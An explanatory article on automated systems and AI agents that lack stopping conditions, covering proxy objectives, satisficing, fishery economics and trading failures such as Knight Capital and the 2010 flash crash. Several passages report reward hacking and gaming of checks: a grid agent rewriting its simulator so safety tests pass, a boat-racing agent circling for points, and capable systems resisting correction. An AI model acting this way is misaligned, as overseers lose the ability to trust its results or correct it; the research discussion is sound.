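# Automated systems without stopping conditions: how they use up resources, and how AI agents could be given goals that can be met

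## What it means for an automated system to have enough

Automated systems buy and sell shares, bid for advertising space, reorder stock and carry out long jobs on computers. Many of them work by raising or lowering a single quantity. A stopping condition is any rule that ends this work, whether it lies in the system's goal, its program or the world around it. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating off when the room reaches the set temperature. A system without a stopping condition carries on until the goods or money run out or someone stops it.

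An optimiser chooses its actions by how well they score on some measure, called its objective. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025), which covers software that improves AI agents, divides an optimiser into a set of options and a method of searching them, with an evaluation function that turns each option's performance into one number. The search may end for many reasons, but the system has enough of something only if having more would not raise its score.

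A system with an unbounded objective never has enough, because more always scores higher. The problem is worse when the system is also a specialist agent, meaning an automated system that has one task and takes no account of anything outside it. A specialist agent that buys printer paper ignores the size of the storeroom, the bank balance and the needs of the next customer unless someone has written these into its score. Its owner hardly wants as much paper as possible. The designer chose the number of units as the score because a program can count them, so that number is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants.

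### Twenty units out of a hundred

Suppose a supplier has 100 units and the owner of a buying agent needs 20. Here are four ways to set up the agent, where *x* is the number of units it ends up holding.

If the score is simply *x*, every unit adds a point, including the twenty-first and the hundredth, so an agent that is working correctly takes all 100.

If an agent holding *x* units scores the smaller of *x* and 20, it has a satiation point, an amount beyond which a further unit adds nothing. Holding 100 units scores the same as holding 20. Past 20, the agent neither gains nor loses by continuing, so its behaviour depends on some detail that nobody thought about, such as which option it evaluates first. Subtracting a hundredth of a point per unit would make 20 the best amount to hold, though an agent that is unsure of its own count may still have a reason to acquire extras.

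The third agent loses a point for every unit the stock is above or below 20. This is a homeostatic objective, which means it keeps a quantity near a target. If 23 units arrive, the score is −3, and the agent sends three back. It never quite finishes, because if someone then takes five units off the shelf, the score falls to −5 and the agent buys again.

The fourth agent has the first one's score, *x*, but the supplier refuses to sell it more than 20.

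| Score | At 10 units | At 20 units | At 100 units | What the 21st unit adds | Units held in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number held | 10 | 20 | 100 | +1 | 100 |
| Smaller of number held and 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | Anything from 20 to 100 |
| Minus the distance from 20 | −10 | 0 | −80 | −1 | 20 |
| Number held, with a cap at 20 | 10 | 20 | Out of reach | +1, if the cap fails | 20 while the cap holds |

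The agent with the target and the agent with the cap normally both end up with 20 units, so a bystander could not tell them apart. They behave differently when something goes wrong with the limit. If a clerk mistypes the cap as 50, the capped agent buys 50. If the supplier applies the cap to each order instead of each customer, the capped agent can place five orders and empty the warehouse. In both cases, the agent with the target would still stop at 20.

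### Where the stop sits

A stop can sit in the goal, in the program or outside both. The satiation point and the target are stops in the goal.

A stop in the program is typically a counter that ends a loop after a fixed number of passes, whatever those passes have achieved. For example, a buying program that orders one item per pass and quits after 20 passes buys 20 units. If the supplier then starts to sell only in packs of five, the same program buys the entire stock of 100 units, because the counter limits the number of passes, not the number of units.

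Most AI agents now rely on stops of this sort. *Building effective agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents as typically large language models (AI systems that learn to predict text) using tools in a loop, and says developers commonly include a stopping condition such as a maximum number of iterations. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual bounds as maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits, budgets and recursion limits. *$\lambda_A$* (2026), a paper on a formal language for describing agents, identified six mechanisms that can end a run in 663 agent configurations from the code-sharing site GitHub. One scans the model's output for a closing phrase instead of counting anything, and works only if the model produces that phrase. Developers can also leave out a step limit. *Loop Control*, part of the documentation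 for the agent-building toolkit AI SDK, describes one type of agent that has no step limit by default and runs until the model stops calling tools or the run reaches some other natural end.

Most hard caps are outside the system, as are the people who can switch it off. A hard cap is a limit that something other than the goal enforces, such as a budget, a quota or a position limit (the most that a trader may hold). A maximum number of steps is also a hard cap, though developers usually write it into the program's own loop. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) measures the effect of a cap on agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents made claims on a shared resource, always with total welfare as the objective. The mean overclaim ratio was 0.64 with no cap, 0.02 with a hidden cap and 0.07 with a visible one. A visible cap may also become a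 target, though the numbers are small. In decisions where the agent's true need was below 30, 16 of 256 requests were for exactly the cap when it was visible, compared with 2 of 256 when it was hidden.

One instruction can include more than one kind of stop. *Loop engineering*, Anthropic's guide for users of its programming agent Claude Code, gives a sample command that asks for a web page to score at least 90 on Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages, and to stop after five tries. The target score is a stop in the goal, and the limit on tries is a stop in the program. A second model checks whether the page has reached 90, so the working model does not have to decide when its own work is good enough. The guide also describes loops for recurring jobs that run until the user cancels them, which is a stop from outside.

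The guide's simplest loop is harder to classify because it ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. If that judgement is sound, a goal has been met, but if it is wrong, the agent either quits early or keeps going until a counter or a person stops it.

### Simon's satisficing

The idea of settling for enough is much older than AI agents. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon objected in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that economic theory credited people with powers of calculation that nobody has. He described a simpler chooser, who sorts outcomes into satisfactory (1) and unsatisfactory (0), divided by an "aspiration level". In his example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. If offers come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before the next arrives, the seller takes the first offer of $15,000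 or more.

Simon expected the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. He replied that the seller may never have both offers at the same time, and that a two-valued scale can be a fair approximation where extra money adds little satisfaction. The same paper applies the idea to linear programming, a standard method for planning under constraints. The planner requires the pay-off to exceed some amount and can stop at the first plan that meets this and the other constraints, without checking whether a better one exists.

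Simon introduced the word "satisficing" the year after the 1955 paper. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) defined it by what the chooser does after finding an alternative that meets the aspiration level: "he would terminate the search and choose that alternative". To satisfice is to accept any option that is good enough instead of seeking the best.

This rule ends a search but does not limit how much the agent takes. The house seller stops because there is only one house to sell. A buying agent that satisfices looks for any order that brings in at least 20 units, so an order for 100 is as acceptable as an order for 20. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that do not maximise, starts from goals of "equal to" a value because a goal of "at least" a value leaves an agent free to maximise. Simon's scheme can fix this problem because it allows a separate aspiration level for each thing that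 matters. If the agent must buy at least 20 of 100 available units and leave at least 80 for other customers, it can only order exactly 20.

Simon also let the aspiration level change. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so an agent built to his description might come to treat 20 units as too few in a well-stocked market. He wanted to reduce the calculation involved in choosing. Restraint in the use of resources was not his subject, and it has not been the main subject of later research. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than sixty years of research and concluded that satisficing typically does worse than optimising where the chooser knows all the options and their odds, and can do better where nobody could know them. Both findings concern the quality of the choice, not how much the chooser takes.

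### Optimisers and loops

Many automated systems that get out of hand are simple loops, though people tend to call them all runaway optimisers. A script that orders one unit every second because its programmer forgot the line that ends it will empty the supplier's stock just as surely as an agent with an unbounded objective. But the script doesn't compare options or measure its results.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an "optimizer" as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. On this definition, behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any optimising. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently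 if its actions had different effects, a criterion that does not require knowing the objective in advance. If the supplier's computer began to treat every purchase order as a return, an optimiser that learned of the change would stop ordering, while the script would keep sending orders until the owner's shelves were empty.

Loops are still relevant to the question of enough, because the supplier loses the same 100 units whether a looping script or an optimiser places the orders. A working counter or hard cap would have saved most of them in both cases. But a script that has reached its cap keeps sending orders that the supplier refuses, while an optimiser with an unbounded objective stands to gain from using a second supplier or a second account with the first. An accident with a loop is therefore good evidence of what happens without a limit, but not of whether a limit would hold against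 a system that gains by getting round it.

An agent built on a language model is a program that runs the model in a loop, where the model picks each next step and often determines whether the loop continues. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) notes that discussions of runaway optimisation have mostly concerned agents trained by reward, and that people often assume language models are safer because they predict text and do not persistently optimise anything. The paper tests that assumption by giving language models simple control tasks that run for many steps.

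### What each kind of evidence can show

Case reports, such as a regulator's account of a trading failure, show that something happened and often how, sometimes minute by minute. They cannot show how often such failures happen, because programs that stop on time are not written up. Researchers can observe ordinary behaviour at full scale in working systems, for instance by tracking bids in an advertising market or catches under a fishing quota, but they usually have to guess what the same system would have done under a different rule.

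Hou and colleagues ran an analysis tool over the source code of 6,549 agent projects, checked its alerts by hand and confirmed 68 loops with no effective bound. Because the tool analyzes code without running it, these are loops that could run indefinitely, and some may never have done so. The count is also incomplete, since a later check found seven failures that the tool had missed, and the survey deliberately excluded agents that get nowhere for reasons that aren't visible in the code.

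Experiments provide the best evidence on causes, because a researcher can change the goal or the cap, hold everything else fixed and compare the results. But their settings are small and artificial, and an agent that overclaims in a toy resource game may behave differently with a real budget. Theory avoids this problem because it describes only what behaviour follows if a system has a certain score and pursues it competently. Researchers still need observation or experiment to find out whether any actual system meets those conditions.

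## Why an unlimited goal uses up resources, and why a limited goal may not stop

Long before anyone built an AI agent, economists worked out how a competent optimiser treats a resource that can run out. They considered a company that owned a whole fishery and wanted to maximise its profit.

### A fishery with one owner

The mathematician Colin Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, argued that the sole owner of a fishery might make the most money by catching every last fish. He disagreed with a 1962 study that Munro and Sumaila (2015) recall in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*. Fleets that share a fishery race each other for the fish, but a sole owner can leave fish in the sea and catch their offspring later. The study held that a private owner would therefore never fish a stock below the size that gives the highest sustainable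 yield (the most a fleet can take each year without shrinking the stock).

The simplest version of the argument assumes that fish cost nothing to catch and sell at a fixed price. Let *x* be the stock in tonnes, *K* the largest stock the water can support, and *r* the yearly growth rate of a very small stock. The stock then grows each year by

*F*(*x*) = *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*)

which is greatest when the stock is half of *K* and zero when the water is full. The owner discounts future income at a yearly rate *d*, for instance because money in the bank earns that much interest.

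Suppose the owner is deciding about one more tonne. Selling it and banking the money brings in *d* tonnes' worth of income a year. Leaving it in the water adds *r*(1 − 2*x*/*K*) tonnes to the yearly growth. The owner should keep fishing as long as the bank pays better, and hold the stock steady where the two returns are equal, which is at

*x* = (*K*/2)(1 − *d*/*r*).

When *d* is at least *r*, this gives zero or a negative number, and adding up all the owner's future profits confirms that the best stock is zero. The catch at any moment equals the growth minus the change in the stock. Integrating by parts then shows that the discounted value of the whole catch, in tonnes, equals the starting stock plus the discounted sum over all future time of *F*(*x*) − *d*·*x*. Because *F*(*x*) − *d*·*x* equals *x*(*r* − *d* − *rx*/*K*), it is negative for every positive stock once *d* reaches *r*, so any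 fish left in the water lower the total.

Suppose a full fish stock, *K*, is 1,000 tonnes and the discount rate is 8% a year. If the growth rate, *r*, is 0.4, the best stock to keep is 0.4*K*, or 400 tonnes. The owner catches 600 tonnes straight away and 96 tonnes every year after that. Those yearly catches are worth 1,200 tonnes today, so the plan is worth 1,800 tonnes in all, compared with 1,000 for catching everything at once. If *r* is only 0.05, keeping half the stock would yield 12.5 tonnes a year, worth about 156 tonnes today, or 656 with the 500 tonnes caught at the start. Catching everything is still worth 1,000 tonnes, so the owner fishes out the stock.

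Both owners have the same unbounded objective, and neither cares about the fish. The first spares 400 tonnes only because the fish multiply faster than invested money grows. The discount rate matters as much as the breeding rate. Munro and Sumaila credit the economist Anthony Scott with noticing, in 1955, that an owner who cares only about the current season will fish as hard as a crowd of competing boats. An automated agent whose score covers only the current run is in the same position, because whatever it leaves behind adds nothing to its score.

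Real fish cost money to catch, and usually more as they become scarce, which protects the last of them. This protection is weak for species that swim in dense schools, because boats can still find them easily when few are left. Clark's own condition allowed for these costs. As Munro and Sumaila give it, extinction is most profitable if even the last fish sells at a profit and *d* is more than twice *r*. By that stricter test, the slow-growing fishery above is not certain to disappear, since *d* is 0.08 and twice *r* is 0.10.

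Economists have disputed how often the conditions hold. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, traced another economist's extinction result to special assumptions about harvesting technology, and found that without them even a very slow-growing species should survive. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, dropped the assumption that benefits rise linearly with the catch, an assumption that fails if, for example, a large catch lowers the price. They found that a high interest rate then justified extinction only when the initial stock was small.

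The argument was still going in 2010. In *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010) argued that the fear of extinction under private ownership had some basis. Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton replied in a comment under the same title that nobody can presume extinction, even where the fish grow very slowly and the discount rate is much higher. The disagreement is about costs, prices and growth rates in actual fisheries. It does not change the logic of the simple case, in which an owner who only wants profit keeps only as much of the stock as is profitable to keep.

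Another remedy is to change what the owner maximises. Munro and Sumaila point out that a public manager can count the existence of the fish as a benefit in itself, and that this can limit fishing even where scarcity does not raise the cost of catching them. A private owner has little reason to count this benefit.

### What the score leaves out

Most designers leave something that people value out of the goals they set. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of the consequences, in which a person cares about several features of the world but gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of them.

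In the model, the person always prefers more of each feature, and all the features draw on the same limited resource, such as money, land or attention. Each feature has a minimum value. The robot's score always rises with each feature it includes, and the robot eventually gets as close as possible to the highest available score.

Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every feature omitted from the score ends up at its floor. The proof is that if an omitted feature were still above its floor, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature in the score, so the state would not be final.

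Draining the omitted features may not be bad in itself, since a person who cared very little about them might gladly make the trade. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore ask when the loss can grow without limit, and find that two conditions together are enough. The first is that at least one omitted feature can fall very low. The second is that pushing the world far in any direction makes it either unachievable or bad. The second condition holds, for example, if each further gain is worth less relative to the resources it takes. Trades that help at first then become harmful, whatever optimisation method the robot uses.

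Their example is a system that recommends content online. It affects advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Because diversity is difficult to measure and well-being extremely difficult, the designers score the system only on revenue and engagement quality.

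Suppose, for example, that no value can fall below zero, and that revenue and quality start at 1 each while diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system increases revenue and quality, the two features it is scored on, all four values reach 5 and the total reaches its maximum of 20. But the system's score is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so it continues until revenue and quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The total is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the total rises and then falls below its starting value for every pair of features the designers could have chosen.

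The proof works only if the score can keep rising. If the recommender's score stopped rising at 10, the system would gain nothing by pushing revenue and quality past 5, and the proof would no longer show that it drains diversity and well-being. But the system would still have no reason to protect them, and it could reach 10 by a more wasteful route. The designers would also have to know that 10 was the right limit.

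### Finding the breaking point beforehand

The recommender's history is an example of Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, the law says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can predict the point at which this happens, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. The paper is about training, which selects a model for its high score, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that selects its own actions.

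Their argument concerns extreme cases. Suppose a company tests thousands of programs and keeps the one with the highest mark. Each mark is the program's true quality plus some error. If quality varies widely and the error is always modest, the winner will be a good program. If the error is occasionally enormous, the winner will probably be a fluke, and testing more programs will mostly turn up bigger flukes. Maier and colleagues draw on results that other researchers proved for particular families of distributions. These results suggest that the outcome depends mainly on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme quality. In the worst case, stronger selection makes the true result worse without limit.

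To know which case applies, a designer would have to compare the score with the true goal. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can write down the true goal of a system meant to satisfy human preferences, so nobody can measure how the errors behave. They judge the harmful case to be a plausible default, but they do not prove it.

In the recommender example, the best stopping place is easy to calculate, but only because someone wrote down the total value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a result that requires much less. It assumes that the robot wastes nothing, so that it reduces an omitted feature only to raise one in its score, and that the score contains the features that currently matter most to the person, relative to the resources they use. Then, in some region around the current state, any rise in the score is a real improvement. If the robot moves slowly enough to stay inside that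 region until the person next checks on it, the person can update the score at each check and be sure of further improvement.

This gives the person a safe distance to travel without revealing where the breaking point is. It also requires knowing which features matter most now and how quickly that changes. The guarantee depends on assuming that the robot wastes nothing. Without that assumption, the best way to avoid the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

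Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result that they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer supplies about what people want, there is some proxy objective that, when optimised to some limited degree, does better than acting with no information. The theorem gives no way to calculate that degree. For practical limits, Marklund and colleagues mention stopping training early and keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself.

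Maier and colleagues also suggest stopping early, with a safety margin. But setting a margin requires knowing where the breaking point is, and by their own account nobody does. In practice, developers would have to choose the limit by checking results as they go, much like the person Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. Maier and colleagues doubt that such checks would work on very capable systems, which would gain by resisting correction. That is a serious reason not to rely on finding the breaking point by passing it, but it matters little for a narrow task whose purpose the owner fully understands. The owner of the buying agent, for example, needs 20 units and knows that buying more won't help.

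A goal with a top score can still be dangerous. Marklund and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes will do disastrously badly unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. They assume that the objective ranks some outcome highest, so the result does not depend on a score that can rise without limit. In one of their illustrations, an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid must reduce outages and pass simulated safety tests. A perfect score is possible, and the agent gets it by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then rewriting the simulator so that the tests still pass.

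The theorem's main version assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, since people who dislike one blackout will probably dislike the next. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that the agent would probably still need too much information.

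### The agent that keeps counting

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips. The AI may keep working after it has made them, because a careful reasoner is never completely certain that it has counted correctly. It can always reduce its doubt by making a few more if the goal is at least a million, or by counting them again if the goal is exactly a million.

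The buying agent whose score levels off at 20 units has the same problem, even if each unit it buys lowers its score by a hundredth of a point. A spare adds a full point if the agent turns out to be one unit short, so the agent should buy one whenever it estimates that the chance of being short is greater than 1 in 100.

Now suppose that the agent scores 1 for holding exactly 20 units and 0 otherwise. It has counted once and is 99% confident that it has 20. Recounting and correcting any mistake would raise its confidence to 99.9%, an expected gain of 0.009 points, so the agent should recount if doing so carries no penalty. Suppose that each further recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so without a penalty, another recount is always worth making.

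A price on recounts ends the sequence.

| Recount | Confidence afterwards | Gain from the recount | Net gain at a cost of 0.001 | Net gain at a cost of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.999 | 0.009 | +0.008 | −0.001 |
| Second | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | −0.0001 | −0.0091 |
| Third | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | −0.00091 | −0.00991 |

With a penalty of 0.01 per recount, the agent stops after its original count, and with a penalty of 0.001 it recounts once. Any fixed penalty above zero will eventually stop it, so the argument applies in full only to an agent that has no penalty for effort.

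The penalty for each recount has to be in proportion to the reward, though. If success were worth 1,000 points instead of 1, the first recount would gain 9 points, and with a penalty of 0.01 per recount the agent would make three of them. A penalty per recount also still allows the agent to make a single huge recount, with new cameras and a second warehouse for sorting the goods. A penalty on the money, energy and computing time that the agent uses would discourage this, unless the list left out something important, which would be a smaller version of the omitted-feature problem.

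### Why settling for "good enough" may not help

Letting the agent stop at some acceptable level of confidence, such as 95%, offers less protection than it seems to. This approach is satisficing, applied to whole plans instead of single purchases. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong writes that "maximising is compatible with satisficing". No plan fails for having too high an expected score, so the plan that a maximiser would choose always passes.

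Ordering 20 units and counting them once gives the buying agent 99% confidence. Buying two sets of counting machines and hiring guards for the storeroom might give 99.99%. Both plans satisfy the agent's rule, and its choice may depend only on the order in which it considers them. An agent that can rewrite its own program poses a greater difficulty, because it could turn itself into a maximiser without violating its rule, whereas a maximiser might lose points by becoming a satisficer.

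Armstrong considered an agent that has to keep its expected score within a range, neither too high nor too low. A commenter objected that such an agent might still acquire vast resources to raise its chance of staying in the range from 99.9% to 99.999%. Armstrong replied that the agent could do this but would not have to. If the range runs from 0.8 to 1, a plan with a 90% chance of scoring 1 is already inside it. A little extra doubt about faulty sensors might lower the expected score to 0.89, which is still inside. Because the agent does not have to be nearly certain of success, it is no longer under pressure to recount.

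The range is also flawed, because an agent can hit an average by mixing extremes. A buying agent that must hold 20 units on average could buy all 100 with a probability of one in five and otherwise buy none. Armstrong conceded that such an agent could follow a maximiser's plan mixed with deliberate inefficiency, and was no real improvement on a satisficer. It could also have a reason to avoid information, as in his example of an agent that must keep its belief in a claim between 0.4 and 0.6 and so avoids a video that would settle the matter. Quantilizers and aspiration-based agents are other attempts to rule out extreme plans.

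An agent may also fail to stop because it never finishes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy objective that gives a small reward for something useful only as a step towards the goal. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward, *M*, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Staying at the intermediate step earns *M*/20 on average, which is more than going for the goal would, so an agent that maximises its average reward stays there. A buying agent with a small bonus for cash in hand could likewise go on raising money and never place an order.

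Maier and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and collect checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the race. The race had a finish line, but the agent could score more by circling than by crossing it.

### Whether real systems maximise anything

The recount argument depends on an agent noticing a gain of 0.009 and acting on it, and there is good reason to doubt that training produces such agents. Maier and colleagues list three sources of error: a model can represent only some of the possible behaviours, its training data are finite, and the training process does not find the best model available. Any one of these is enough to make the trained system fall short of its objective, and in practice all three are present. An agent built on a language model may stop when the model classifies the job as done,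 without calculating the value of a recount.

Maier and colleagues regard these errors as a danger because they make a system's behaviour harder to predict. The errors are not especially likely to make the system stop. An imperfect optimiser might stop after one count, or keep counting because of a habit from training, even when each recount takes more effort than it is worth. In the second case, a penalty on effort would not help, because the agent would not be weighing the penalty.

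How far an imperfect optimizer depletes a resource depends on the case. On the path described above, the recommender has to reach about 99% of its highest possible score before the total value falls below the original 16. At 95%, the total would be about 17.8, so people would still be better off than without the recommender. The slow-growing fishery has no such margin, because every extra tonne caught early adds to the owner's profit. Even a clumsy owner who keeps making small improvements to the plan will eventually catch all the fish.

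## Trading programs that kept trading

The best records of automated systems that failed to stop come from financial markets, where exchanges log every order and regulators can make a firm explain its actions. In the main cases, each trading program followed a fixed rule for buying or selling a set amount rather than optimising in the strict sense, so there was a point at which its work was done.

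### Knight Capital loses count

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, while trying to fill 212 small customer orders, it traded more than 397 million shares in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The fullest account is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the case against Knight by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator of US share trading. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

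The fault was in SMARS, Knight's order router. The router took a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. Power Peg, an old function in the router, had a counter that added up the shares traded so far, and it stopped sending child orders when the total reached the size of the parent order.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. After the move, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, but nobody retested it.

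This did no harm for seven years, because nothing switched Power Peg on. In July 2012, Knight prepared for the New York Stock Exchange's new scheme for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote new router code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed.

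When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg. The server kept sending child orders as the exchanges filled them. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it had no link to pass this on to the router.

The 212 customer orders led to 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 per order and about 1,500 a second. By the end Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned. The SEC counted 37 stocks in which Knight did more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

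A customer's order for a few hundred shares is a very limited goal. The limit had no effect at Knight because the part of the system placing orders could not detect that the customer's order had been filled.

### Why Knight's other limits did not help

A hard cap should catch this kind of fault because it does not depend on the faulty program. Knight had several controls that might have done this.

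When the exchanges reported a trade that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order, the shares went into a holding account called the 33 Account. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. They grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have stopped the router almost at once.

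Senior staff saw positions building up in the 33 Account as the market opened. They were watching PMON, Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, which displayed positions only after the trades had happened. It could not block orders and sent no automatic alerts. It did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them already, and its figures were late and inaccurate in heavy trading. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where these were coming from.

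Knight also had a control that kept order prices within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of that kind. Even if it had covered them, it would have been little use, because the problem was that the router was sending too many orders, and each one could be reasonably priced.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight staff that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

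Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. While the router was still trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still held the old code, so the next orders to arrive with the flag set activated Power Peg there too. Knight had no written procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

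Knight already had automatic stops in one of its trading groups, where certain strategies shut down when their profits or losses passed a limit. It had not fitted anything similar to the router, even after a warning the year before. In October 2011, one of its desks ran a weekend test and mistakenly used the test data to quote live prices on Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system that had failed but did not ask whether other systems could also send orders by mistake.

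### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The trading program at the centre of the 2010 flash crash counted its sales correctly and stopped at its target of 75,000 contracts. A US fund manager, later identified as Waddell & Reed, had decided to sell the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its share portfolio against a falling market. They were E-mini futures, which track the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

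*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report on the crash by staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The selling program started at 2:32 p.m. New York time. It was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". So it had a total to sell and a rate of selling, but no lowest acceptable price and no minimum period over which to spread the sales.

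Trading volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb, because it counts a contract again each time someone resells it. Suppose the program sells 1,000 contracts to a dealer, who sells them to a second dealer, who sells them to a third. The volume is 3,000, though the market has absorbed only 1,000. The program's target for the next minute therefore rises by 270 contracts instead of 90.

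Dealers had good reason to resell the contracts they bought that afternoon. Kirilenko and colleagues studied the fast-trading firms and market makers who normally buy from sellers and soon sell again. The combined holdings of these firms did not exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days in the study. That was less than a tenth of what the program had to sell, so other buyers had to be willing to keep the rest.

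By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The broad market fell 5 to 6% in under five minutes.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-mini contracts for five seconds. The safeguard guards against chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to buy or sell once the price reaches a certain level. In a thin market, each of these orders can move the price far enough to trigger the next. The exchange halts trading in the E-mini if such a chain would move its price by more than six index points. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then finds a new price by auction.

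The pause held up everyone's trades long enough that buyers could return. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon rose. The sell program continued after the pause, selling its remaining 40,000 contracts during the recovery, and finished about twenty minutes after it began.

The halt applied only to the futures, and some companies' shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) repeats the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 to one cent and recovered to $39.51 in about four minutes.

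### How much the sell program caused

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected to the attention on its customer. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that the seller made less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline. More than half of the program's sales came while the price was rising. The seller made a similar defence in a statement that appears in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, arguing that the gap between buying and selling prices had widened for less than one second during its trades.

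These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the program was designed to keep its share of volume near 9% however much damage it did. It used the previous minute's volume, so its share would also drop whenever trading sped up, as happened in the crash. A better measure is how many contracts other people had to end up holding, and that number was very large. The joint report found that the program produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of that year.

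CME Group also had an interest in how the crash was explained, since it ran the futures market. CME Group (2015) stated that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. According to Kirilenko and colleagues' reading of the joint report, however, the triggering event took place in that market.

US authorities later identified another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel. This practice, known as spoofing, makes other traders think that many people want to sell. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the market that day. Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

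Aldrich and colleagues, who had examined every E-mini order at millisecond intervals, doubted that Sarao's orders mattered much. The orders stood well away from the current price, and on the days they tested, order imbalances that far out had almost no relation to later price movements. Sarao also cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, about two minutes before the sharpest fall began. They concluded that nervous markets and the large, badly executed sale were enough to explain the crash. In their simulation, such a sale could set off a crash without any news, though this shows only that the explanation is possible.

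*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) puts more weight on the links between markets. Some traders normally buy futures when these are cheap and sell the matching shares, which spreads a large sale over both markets. Menkveld and Yueshen found suggestive evidence that this trade broke down, leaving the seller to depend on buyers in the futures market alone.

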